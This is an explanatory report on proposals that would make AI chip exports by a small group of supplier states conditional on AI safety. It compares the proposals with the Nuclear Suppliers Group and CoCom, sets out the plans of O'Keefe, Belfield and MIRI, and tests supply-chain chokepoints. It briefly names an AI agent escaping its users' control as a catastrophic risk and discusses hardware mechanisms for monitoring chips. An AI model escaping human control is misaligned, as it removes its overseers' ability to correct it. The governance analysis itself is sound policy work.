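# Proposals for a Group of Chip-Supplying States as the Core of AI Governance

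## How AI chips are made and what a suppliers group is

Companies train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) on AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors that do very large numbers of calculations in parallel. Data centres use thousands of these chips together, and the computing power the chips supply is called compute. A few firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany carry out the hardest steps in making them. Some writers on AI governance have proposed that the governments of these states form a suppliers group, an arrangement in which states that produce a sensitive good agree on common conditions for exporting it. The members would allow exports of AI chips, and of the machines for making them, only on terms that serve the safe development of AI. The usual model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members have set common terms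 for nuclear exports since the 1970s.

### From design to data centre

An AI chip starts as a design. Engineers at Nvidia, the American company that leads this step, decide how the processor will handle its calculations and then lay out well over a hundred billion transistors, the tiny switches that carry them out. Because nobody can place so many by hand, the engineers use design software, mostly from two other American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, to turn a description of the circuit into a geometric pattern and to find errors before paying for production.

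Nvidia has no chip factory. It sends the pattern to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or a firm that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC builds up the circuit in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, a lithography machine projects the pattern onto the coating, and other machines etch material away or deposit more of it. The cycle repeats dozens of times over months. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with light of 13.5 nanometres wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it gets their mirrors and lasers from Germany. American and Japanese firms lead in most other tools. According to the think tank CSIS's 2023 study *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, American companies were the only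 or dominant suppliers of several kinds of deposition, etching and process-control equipment, while Japan dominated the tools that handle the light-sensitive coating.

The processor needs fast memory because it would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix in South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. TSMC joins the processor and memory stacks on one base with very dense wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Server makers, often Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, then build the packages into servers for data centres, where thousands of AI chips work together as one machine. American cloud companies run the largest numbers of these chips and rent out part of the capacity.

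| Step | Leading firm | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence | United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Fabrication of the processor | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | South Korea |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
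| Servers | Foxconn | Taiwan |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States |

Some of these leaders would be much harder to replace than others. Several companies can assemble a server, but foundries can buy EUV machines only from ASML.

### Why compute attracts governance proposals

The standard argument for governing AI through this chain comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes. It starts from the three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who holds a dataset or understands an algorithm can easily pass it on, whereas chips are physical objects. The paper argues that compute is easier to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few firms produce it.

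Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes a building that is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each system of eight chips uses 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 systems draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Satellite images reveal most sites of this kind, but not what the chips are computing. Sastry and colleagues also concede that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant.

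Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, for example by unplugging it from the network. Ideas can't be controlled this way, and when the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, it failed. Cloud services make exclusion harder because a customer abroad can rent AI chips without importing any. The provider can still cut that customer off, but only if it knows who the customer is and has a reason to act.

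Regulators can also count chips and look up how fast each one calculates, how much memory it has and how quickly it exchanges data with its neighbours. This lets them write numerical thresholds into law. They can use these figures to work out the most that a data centre's owner could train, but not what the owner is actually training.

The small number of producers matters most for a suppliers group, because refusing to sell achieves little if the buyer can go to someone else. Sastry and colleagues report that TSMC had about 90 percent of the foundry market for the most advanced chips in 2020, with Samsung holding the rest, and that Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. These figures are several years old, but a newcomer could not quickly replace a supplier that refused to sell, because EUV machines took decades and billions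 of dollars to develop.

All of this assumes that the most capable AI systems, which pose the gravest risks, will continue to need the most compute. Sastry and colleagues describe several ways that link could weaken. Better algorithms may get the same result from fewer chips, developers may learn to spread training over many sites, and some narrow models may be dangerous even though they need little compute. Controls also give excluded states a reason to build their own supply chain. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, published later the same year, co-author Belfield (2024) accepts that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if progress stopped depending on ever more compute.

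### Export licences and the foreign direct product rule

Governments already decide where many AI chips may go. Their basic tool is the export licence, which is official permission to send a listed good to a particular buyer. The exporter describes the goods, the recipient and the intended use, and officials then grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles chip licences.

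Officials normally refuse licence applications under a "presumption of denial", which CSIS describes as a ban in practice. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. In January 2026 BIS moved certain AI chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review under strict conditions, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Sellers still needed a licence, but they had a better chance of getting one.

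A licence requirement usually binds exporters on a government's own territory. The foreign direct product rule extends American requirements to some goods made abroad. Suppose a company in Beijing orders AI chips from a foundry in Taiwan that uses American etching machines. Neither company is American, and the chips would go straight from Taiwan to China. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, US export law covers a listed foreign chip if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology or software. The foundry therefore needs a US licence, in addition to any that Taiwan requires.

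The reach of US export controls grew again in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce, but kept the worldwide scope of the direct product rule for AI chips. BIS also added licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. Exporters anywhere now also need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) explained that buyers could otherwise get around limits on physical shipments by remote access through third countries.

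The direct product rule's effectiveness depends on how well foundries know their customers. TSMC made chips that ended up with Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* cites this as evidence that shell companies and intermediary design firms can hide the real buyer. The rule also draws mixed reactions from allies. According to Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official quoted in Casey's (2023) report for the US Congress, *Export Controls—International Coordination*, some resent American jurisdiction over their companies, while others welcome it because they share the aim but lack the legal powers or political will to act themselves.

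Where foreign firms can manage without American technology, the United States needs their governments to agree to restrict exports. CSIS judged that China would probably have needed decades to replace, on its own, the chipmaking equipment that American firms stopped selling it in October 2022, but might have needed only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Exporters also have an interest in coordination, since none wants to give up a sale that a foreign competitor then makes.

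### The Nuclear Suppliers Group, CoCom and Wassenaar

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) grew out of a failure of export policy. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium it had made in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. Seven major supplier states began meeting in London the next year. By 1978 they had agreed on a list of goods and conditions for selling them. The group now has 48 participating governments, including the United States, Russia and China. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) briefly explains how the group works.

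The members maintain two common lists. The "trigger list" covers nuclear material and goods designed for nuclear use, such as reactor parts and gas centrifuges. The second list covers dual-use goods, including certain valves, pumps and lasers, that ordinary industry also needs. The members added it in 1992, after they learned that Iraq had diverted such imports to a secret weapons programme. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says its members consider whether would-be weapons makers have sought a dual-use item and whether controls on it are feasible. Their technical experts also discuss dropping items that have become too widely available to control.

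Members attach common conditions to sales of goods on the trigger list, including sales to each other. The receiving government must promise not to use the goods for nuclear explosions, to protect them to agreed standards, and to hold any later recipient to the same terms. A state without recognised nuclear-weapon status must also have a full-scope safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which lets the agency monitor and inspect all the state's nuclear activities. For dual-use goods, members use looser criteria, such as whether the item suits the declared purpose and whether the buyer has a history of secret procurement.

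Members change the lists and guidelines by consensus, so a single government can block a change. The group is not based on a treaty and has no formal secretariat. Each government writes the guidelines into its own law, and its own officials, not the group, approve or refuse each export licence. In the United States, the Energy Department, the Commerce Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) do this, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Governments tell one another about refusals, especially for dual-use goods, and a government considering a sale that another has refused consults that government first. Otherwise a buyer could go from one supplier to the next until one agreed.

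No one verifies that members apply the guidelines correctly, and members have made exceptions to them. In 2008, on American initiative, the group exempted India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards, although India had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia and China claimed exceptions, which other members thought unjustified, for sales to India and Pakistan. Reitmann also reports that members share less information as relations between them worsen. Even so, many governments outside the group apply its guidelines voluntarily. The group says that almost all its members' refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards, so access has depended mostly on the buyer's conduct.

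From 1950 to 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) restricted sales to the Soviet Union, its allies and China. It had what can be called a denial purpose: its members withheld goods to keep named rivals behind. Most NATO members belonged, and Japan and Australia joined later, but CoCom never had more than 17 members. Casey describes it as an informal body that never published its control lists and changed them only by consensus. Each member could veto another's sale of certain highly controlled goods to a target country. Policy specialists now call a small, closed group like this a plurilateral regime, in contrast to a broad multilateral one.

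The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, including electronics and computers. By its own account, it has 42 participating states, including Russia, and is not directed against any state. Members agree on the control lists by consensus, which has become hard to reach among governments with opposing interests. Each member decides on its own exports, and no other member can veto them.

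A group of chip suppliers would begin with a stronger hold on its market than nuclear suppliers have. Belfield puts the number of manufacturers worldwide at between 6 and 59 for each dual-use good under the NSG, compared with one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. But while nuclear exporters can find out whether a buyer has accepted IAEA safeguards, AI chip exporters have no comparable inspectorate, and governments have not agreed on what inspectors should look for. Current American controls on AI chips are closer to CoCom's than to the NSG's, since they depend largely on where the buyer and its parent company are based. Under a safety condition, a state could instead buy AI chips only if it met agreed standards for developing AI safely.

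## Proposals to make AI safety a condition of chip supply

Proposals to make AI safety a condition of chip supply differ mainly in their purpose and in the role they give China. Some would let AI development continue under common safety standards, beginning with the United States and its allies. Others would halt the most advanced training, and their proponents think a halt could last only if the United States and China enforced it together.

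### A bargain led by the United States and its allies

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies use their position in the chip supply chain to found a new international framework. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower committed the United States to promoting peaceful uses of nuclear energy and limiting its dangers. Members would commit to regulating their own AI developers, sharing the benefits of AI widely, and stopping outsiders from undercutting either effort.

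The regulation would cover only frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at the leading edge of capability, and only catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone engineer a pathogen or an AI agent escaping its users' control. Developers would test each model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. If a model had them, common rules would determine whether the developer could release it and with what safeguards. Other models would fall outside the framework, and each member could treat them as it liked. Governments would identify frontier developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud compute.

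The states that gain most from AI would share the benefits by paying for programmes in other member states, especially in the Global South. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants the recipient states to lead the drafting of the terms. Some feel that similar nuclear programmes delivered less than promised, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

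Under the third commitment, non-proliferation, members would coordinate their export controls on AI chips and the inputs to them, and could extend the controls to large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model, so developers would also have to protect them from theft. O'Keefe expects the arrangement to look much like CoCom at first, though he suggests procedures to keep the more powerful members from acting alone.

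O'Keefe intends the three commitments to support one another. Regulation and export controls cost members money, and benefit-sharing compensates them. Export controls protect members from competitors that skip the safety rules, and make it harder for a state to get the same technology without joining. But he points out that generous benefits could undermine the controls, because a state might accept chips or weights, then leave the framework and keep them. Members could more safely offer access to models running in their own data centres, because they could cut off that access.

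O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. Members would instead negotiate standards in a central organisation and write them into their own laws, as many states do with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and the most influential states would also use intelligence and law enforcement to find violations. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software. This threat would be serious for a state that imports all its chips, but much weaker for the United States, whose companies design the chips and run the largest data centres. The states that make the lithography machines, memory and processors would have to act together to put similar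 pressure on Washington.

O'Keefe considers the nuclear analogy imperfect because AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. He notes that nuclear inspectors took decades to develop their methods, and that nobody yet knows whether governments could verify AI rules at a cost members would accept, or whether monitoring mechanisms on chips would withstand a well-funded attacker. Arms-control bodies have also struggled for money, and the proposed body would need a lot. He thinks the plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith, because a government that builds AI for its own security, or relies on a national champion to do so, has less reason to be strict. He leaves open whether only democracies may join, because excluding China would seriously weaken the framework if China could make its own advanced chips.

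In JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a graduate law student at Harvard supports the framework but asks what the United States would gain by sharing its best technology with states that might give nothing back or might use it against America's allies. She answers that China could otherwise make the offer first and build its own group. She would also invite states that are not fully like-minded but could one day make their own chips, because leaving them out might lead to rival coalitions.

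### Certification before import

Belfield ties chip sales more closely to a finding about safety. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, written in 2024 and posted in 2025, members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that a new International AI Agency had found compliant with its safeguards. They would also control the very advanced equipment needed to make such chips. The model is Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which links nuclear exports to IAEA safeguards.

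The agency would set standards for risk assessment, model testing and security, monitor compliance, and help more countries use frontier AI. Belfield thinks it could grow out of the network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. He contrasts it with the International AI Organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, which would certify whole jurisdictions. His agency would monitor individual companies and data centres, and might eventually inspect them. To protect trade secrets, inspectors could check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering. Belfield sees even these limited inspections as a distant goal, noting that the IAEA did not settle its standard inspection agreement until the early 1970s, some thirteen years after its founding.

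In his view the chip agreement needs the active participation of only a few states: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would build it in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip receives a unique identifier, and companies report transfers to a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin with.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder answers for a missing chip. Auditors check a random sample, which should usually be enough because a frontier training run needs so many chips.
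3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips. One feature would time a chip's reply to a coded message to check roughly where it is. Another would slow or stop the chip unless an outside party kept renewing its permission to run.
4. Members withhold advanced chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

The first three phases would also help the United States and its allies enforce their present export controls, which are meant to deny access to chips. Only the fourth adds a safety condition. Belfield counts this as an advantage, since governments can strengthen controls they already want and decide about the rest later. But it also means they could complete most of the programme without asking buyers about safety.

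Belfield's main explanation for why exporters would take the last step is the threat of a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. If the members made their own AI companies carry out costly tests and accept audits, another state could attract developers by requiring neither. The members would lose business to it, and a dangerous system trained there could harm them too, so they would have both an economic and a security reason to refuse it chips. Belfield adds that a haven could not rely on a stockpile for long, because new generations of chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. The economic reason depends on the members having demanding rules at home, because a haven could not undercut lax rules by much.

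Belfield concedes three downsides. The agreement would encourage smuggling, research into training with less compute, and attempts to build independent supply chains. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it might seem unfair because it divides states into those allowed to have a powerful technology and those that are not, and large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent this. It could also increase tension with China.

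He replies that present export controls already create the incentives to evade. He also argues that they cut China off whatever it does, while his agreement would offer it a way back. This second argument is weaker than it was in 2024, because American officials now review licences for certain AI chips bound for China case by case, so a strict safety condition might leave Chinese buyers with less than they can get today. On fairness, he notes that the agreement would affect few goods, since he and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips account for fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

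### A treaty with China at its centre

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would use chip supply to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt might last for decades, during which people could go on using existing AI. Scher and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods.

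The draft treaty puts the United States and China at the centre because neither could bring about a global halt alone. If the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in an estimated six months or so. If both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two states would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of a Coalition Technical Body that runs the treaty from day to day. Other states would join as parties, and some might gain seats on the council. Taiwan's political status complicates membership, so the draft's commentary suggests copying an existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

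The treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Parties must also bring every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days.

The cluster limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed, in a low-precision number format, perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. At that rate, the owner of a permitted, unmonitored cluster could cross the lower threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week, but reaching the upper threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> would take two years, which is impractical. In 2025 such a cluster cost around $500,000, more than nearly all hobbyists could afford.

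Article VI covers production. Inspectors would track each new AI chip from the manufacture of its processor and high-bandwidth memory through testing, packaging and assembly to its installation in a declared facility. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap the world's yearly output to prevent states from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty. MIRI's *Summary* explains that the treaty relies on hardware controls because software is much harder to monitor.

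Under the article, officials would presume approval when one party sells AI chips to another, and presume denial when the buyer is outside the treaty. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between parties, would need the council's consensus, after an assessment of whether the buyer might divert the equipment or withdraw from the treaty. A parallel treaty draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the same explanation for the stricter rule on equipment. AI chips typically last a few years, while a factory can produce them for much longer, and a state might join the treaty, build its own supply chain and then leave.

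As written, the equipment rule would take a great deal of power from the suppliers. The Netherlands would need American and Chinese consent before ASML could ship an EUV machine to South Korea. Scher and colleagues say that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might join the council, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have good reason to insist on seats before signing.

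States would have an incentive to join because members could keep making and using AI chips under supervision. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that members could offer poorer states access to their computing clusters and help with costs, and could ban imports of AI services from non-members. A member that withdrew would have twelve months to help neutralise its large clusters. The council could respond to violations by demanding more monitoring, requiring a state to give up hardware or calling for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb hardware used for a prohibited project in any country, and the other members would agree not to retaliate.

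With China as a member, inspectors would monitor Chinese chip factories too, which would close the gap that worried O'Keefe. But the treaty would require far more of its members than a suppliers group would. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead in AI and that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

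### Registries and self-monitoring chips

Some proposals would start with weaker measures. *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, a paper from the think tank Centre for Future Generations for Italy's G7 presidency, recommends that the G7 countries found an International Compute Governance Consortium. It would be open to all states, including China, and its members would govern it jointly. Owners of large clusters would report the clusters' location, capacity and users to a Global Compute Registry, along with any transfers to non-members. The consortium would assess the economic, social and environmental effects of compute use and draw up standards. It would not withhold chips from anyone, a step the paper leaves to a possible later organisation that would build on the registry.

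*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a "safety-conditioned export framework" in which manufacturers would build the safety condition into the chip itself, using tamper-resistant modules that auditors can check. Manufacturers could then sell to more countries, because even a hostile buyer would be bound by the limits set in the hardware. The plan fails if the buyer can disable the module. Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues, expect that mechanisms able to resist covert attacks by capable states would take two to five years to develop. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress.

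| Proposal | Members | What it controls | Condition | Administering body | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | US and democratic allies at the core; most willing states may join | AI chips, their inputs, large-scale cloud compute, high-risk weights | Domestic safety regulation to common standards | Central organisation with inspections and peer review | Expulsion and loss of access |
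| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | US, Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea at the core | Most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them | Compliance with the agency's safeguards | International AI Agency | No advanced chips until the state complies |
| Superintelligence agreement (Scher and colleagues) | US and China at the centre; all states may join | AI chips, chipmaking equipment, other advanced chips | Training limits, declared clusters, inspections | Executive Council and Coalition Technical Body | Sanctions, loss of hardware, force as a last resort |
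| Compute consortium (Centre for Future Generations) | Founded by the G7; all states may join | Nothing at first; owners report large clusters | None for buying chips | International Compute Governance Consortium | None specified |

### The argument in five premises

The case for a suppliers group that sells only to states with safe AI development depends on five premises:

1. Frontier AI needs many advanced chips.
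2. A few friendly states control inputs that makers of these chips cannot do without.
3. Those states can agree on terms of sale.
4. A state that they exclude cannot soon make up the loss.
5. The group will use its power for safety.

If all five premises hold, the group can offer other states a choice between safe development and no frontier development, but the offer is much weaker if any one of them fails. Because the superintelligence treaty includes the main rival, it needs far more than agreement among friendly states and so relies on a changed version of the second premise.

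Even people who take the supplier states' power seriously have doubted the fourth and fifth premises. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls it outdated to treat American chips as a permanent chokepoint, partly because of reported smuggling through third countries. Suppliers may also use their power for goals other than safety. The research organisation Forethought describes a deal in which middle powers would keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to American frontier AI, and would threaten to sell to China instead. In early 2026 American officials considered a draft that would have made chip licences depend on how much computing power a company wanted to acquire, according to Fudan University, but withdrew it before issuing it.

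### Does frontier AI still need many advanced chips?

The first premise is true of the leading models. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips. Barnett, who also co-wrote the superintelligence treaty, adds that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he thought a further 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030.

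But the compute needed for any given level of ability keeps falling as developers find better algorithms. Barnett cites estimates that it shrinks by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, a range wide enough to change the policy conclusion. For example, a capability might first require 100,000 chips. If the length of the training run stays fixed, that capability would come within reach of 16 chips, the largest unmonitored cluster under the superintelligence treaty, after about eight years at the slowest rate and just over two at the fastest.

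The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 illustrates the trend. Scher and colleagues put it near the state of the art in August 2025, although its developers trained it with about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly a seventh of Belfield's figure for the 2023 model GPT-4.

Defenders of compute governance can reply that training the most capable models still takes the most compute. Better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips, who can use the savings to train more capable models. A state without chips can reproduce last year's models while others build better ones. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that research outside a coalition could, in an extreme case, cancel the coalition's compute advantage, but expects this to take a compute-poor state many years.

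How much this reply helps depends on the group's goal. If the group wants other governments to accept safety rules in exchange for chips, a moving frontier is enough, because a state that wants the best models will keep needing new chips. The reply helps much less if the group wants to prevent access to a particular dangerous capability. A model that can help design a pathogen remains dangerous after newer models have surpassed it, and each year more people can afford to train its equal. Denying chips would then delay access, which might be worthwhile if governments used the time to prepare defences. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would always keep up, and mention biological weapons as a possible case where they would not.

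They therefore combine chip controls with limits on research into more efficient training methods and better chips. They describe these limits as unwelcome but necessary, because a single invention can make a compute threshold obsolete. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. O'Keefe and Belfield rely on controls over chips, models and developers without a comparable ban on research, so the barriers to any particular capability would weaken faster under their plans.

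Distributed training, in which developers split one training run among many sites, need not reduce the total demand for chips, but it weakens the assumption that a dangerous project needs one large, visible data centre. This would do little to undermine a complete refusal to sell chips to a state, but it could seriously undermine a scheme that leaves small clusters unmonitored, since a developer might link many of them. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data flows, though a skilled adversary might disguise the traffic.

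Chip controls are least effective once a dangerous model exists. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on only a few, and Barnett says the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a dangerous model could do AI research, its owner could use it to find better algorithms without another large training run.

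## What counts as a chokepoint

The case for a suppliers group depends on a few friendly states controlling inputs that other states cannot soon replace. A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that few firms can perform and that buyers cannot replace while the suppliers still need leverage. A government that withholds a good to win a trade concession may need leverage for only weeks, whereas enforcing a treaty that halts AI development might require it for decades. The same step can therefore be a strong chokepoint in a trade dispute but a weak one for enforcing a treaty.

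### A test in five parts

Five questions help to show how strong a chokepoint is:

1. How many firms supply the good? The fewer there are, the fewer places a refused buyer can turn to.
2. How long would the buyer need to replace them, whether by finding another supplier, making the good at home or redesigning its products to do without?
3. Can one government legally stop the sale? If several governments have to act together, any of them can let the good through.
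4. How much compute would the buyer lose, and how soon?
5. What does refusal cost the seller, including anything the buyer's government does in return?

Finished AI chips do well on the fourth question because a buyer who cannot get them loses compute at once. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

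The answer to the fifth question changes with the market. The think tank CNAS (2026) found in May that chipmakers could not keep up with demand and would need years to add capacity. While the shortage lasts, a company barred from selling to China can sell the same chips elsewhere. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, notes that American officials must deny exports to China if they find that the orders would divert chips from US customers. If the shortage ended, each blocked sale would cost the seller more, and companies would have a stronger reason to lobby against the controls.

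### What a count of manufacturers shows

Belfield takes his count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use nuclear good from a 2019 study by Doyle. For chips, he relies on his own earlier work with Sastry and colleagues. He counts one to three companies at many steps in one passage and a single company in another.

A buyer refused by one of 59 manufacturers can try the other 58, and export officials have to watch them all, whereas the government of a sole manufacturer can see every sale. Belfield adds that several near-monopolies in the chip industry earn high profits despite other companies' attempts to compete, which suggests that newcomers face high barriers.

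The number of suppliers depends on how narrowly one defines the good. Many companies make chips, far fewer make advanced chips, and one company makes most of the very best. A narrow definition gives a low number, but buyers may manage with a product just outside it, as Chinese factories do with older lithography machines. A good may also have only one manufacturer because few people want it, in which case another company could copy it quickly.

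The number of firms can differ from the number of governments that must agree. Withholding a product made by three suppliers requires one government's decision if all three are in the same country, but three decisions if each is in a different country. When only one company makes a machine, its home government also has power over the other members of a suppliers group, because they cannot withhold the machine without that government, which can ask for something in return.

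The Nuclear Suppliers Group controls dual-use goods even though dozens of manufacturers make some of them. A suppliers group can therefore work without monopolies if its members coordinate closely. Chip suppliers would find coordination easier because there are fewer of them, but their small number does not establish how long they could keep a buyer from finding a substitute, or whether they would be willing to bear the cost.

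### Chip-design software in 2025

Belfield lists design software among the key chokepoints, along with wafers, EUV machines and advanced optics. The US government used the software chokepoint against China in the spring of 2025 by restricting exports. Synopsys, Cadence and the German company Siemens together held more than 70 percent of the Chinese market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025).

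BIS imposed the restrictions without a new public rule, by sending "is-informed" letters, which notify a particular company that it needs a licence. *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) gives the date of Cadence's letter as 23 May, and *US lifts chip design export curbs on China* (Ma and Zhong, 2025) gives the same date for Siemens's. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May (Synopsys, 2025).

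Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) sets out the terms from Cadence's public filing. Cadence needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer design software and technology in two categories of the US control list, 3D991 and 3E991. The requirement applied whenever a party to the transaction was in China, including foreign companies' offices there, or was a Chinese military user anywhere in the world. Although the rule only required a licence, the companies cut off Chinese customers.

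On 2 July BIS withdrew the restrictions with immediate effect, 40 days after the date of the first letters. Siemens resumed sales and support, and the two American companies began to restore access. TechNode's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens resume EDA supply to China* (2025) suggests that the reversal resulted from trade talks in June. The research firm Trivium China (2025) notes that those talks, held in London, did not end the restrictions immediately, and says the ban looked "more like a negotiating tactic" to force progress. Catenaa's *US Lifts Restrictions On Chip Design Software on China* (2025) links the restrictions to a dispute over Chinese shipments of rare earths, and their removal to a deal between the US and Chinese governments.

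Design software does well on the first and third parts of the test. Three firms dominated the market, and a single government could stop all three within days, even though one of the firms was German.

The episode was too short to show how long Chinese companies would need to replace the software. Trivium China says that Chinese chip designers depend heavily on it and that a lasting ban would have been disproportionately disruptive. But a ban would have affected compute slowly, because engineers use the software before production begins. A factory can keep making chips from finished designs while work on the next generation stalls. A 40-day ban could delay some new chips but would reduce China's compute very little.

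Refusing to sell also cost the software companies more than it would cost a chip company during a shortage. A chip company could sell the same chips to another buyer, but a software company can make as many copies as it likes, so turning away one customer gives it nothing extra to sell to others. Synopsys suspended its financial forecasts after receiving its letter while it assessed the impact, according to Wccftech's *Trump Administration Removes Chip Design Software Restrictions On China*. The American government also had to weigh the restrictions against what China could withhold in return.

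The software worked as a chokepoint in a short trade dispute. It is much less certain that it could support a safety condition, because suppliers would have to keep refusing to sell for as long as the buyer failed to meet the standard, even if the buyer's government offered something valuable in another field. The United States reopened access after less than six weeks, and the published terms of the restrictions had nothing to do with how Chinese companies developed AI. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described American policy as divided between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them firmly.

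### Flow and stock

Even a chokepoint that passes all five parts of the test gives suppliers control mainly over the flow of compute (the chips a state adds each year) and much less over the stock (the chips it already has). Unless manufacturers have built in a way to disable chips remotely, a state can keep using the ones it bought before the suppliers refused to sell.

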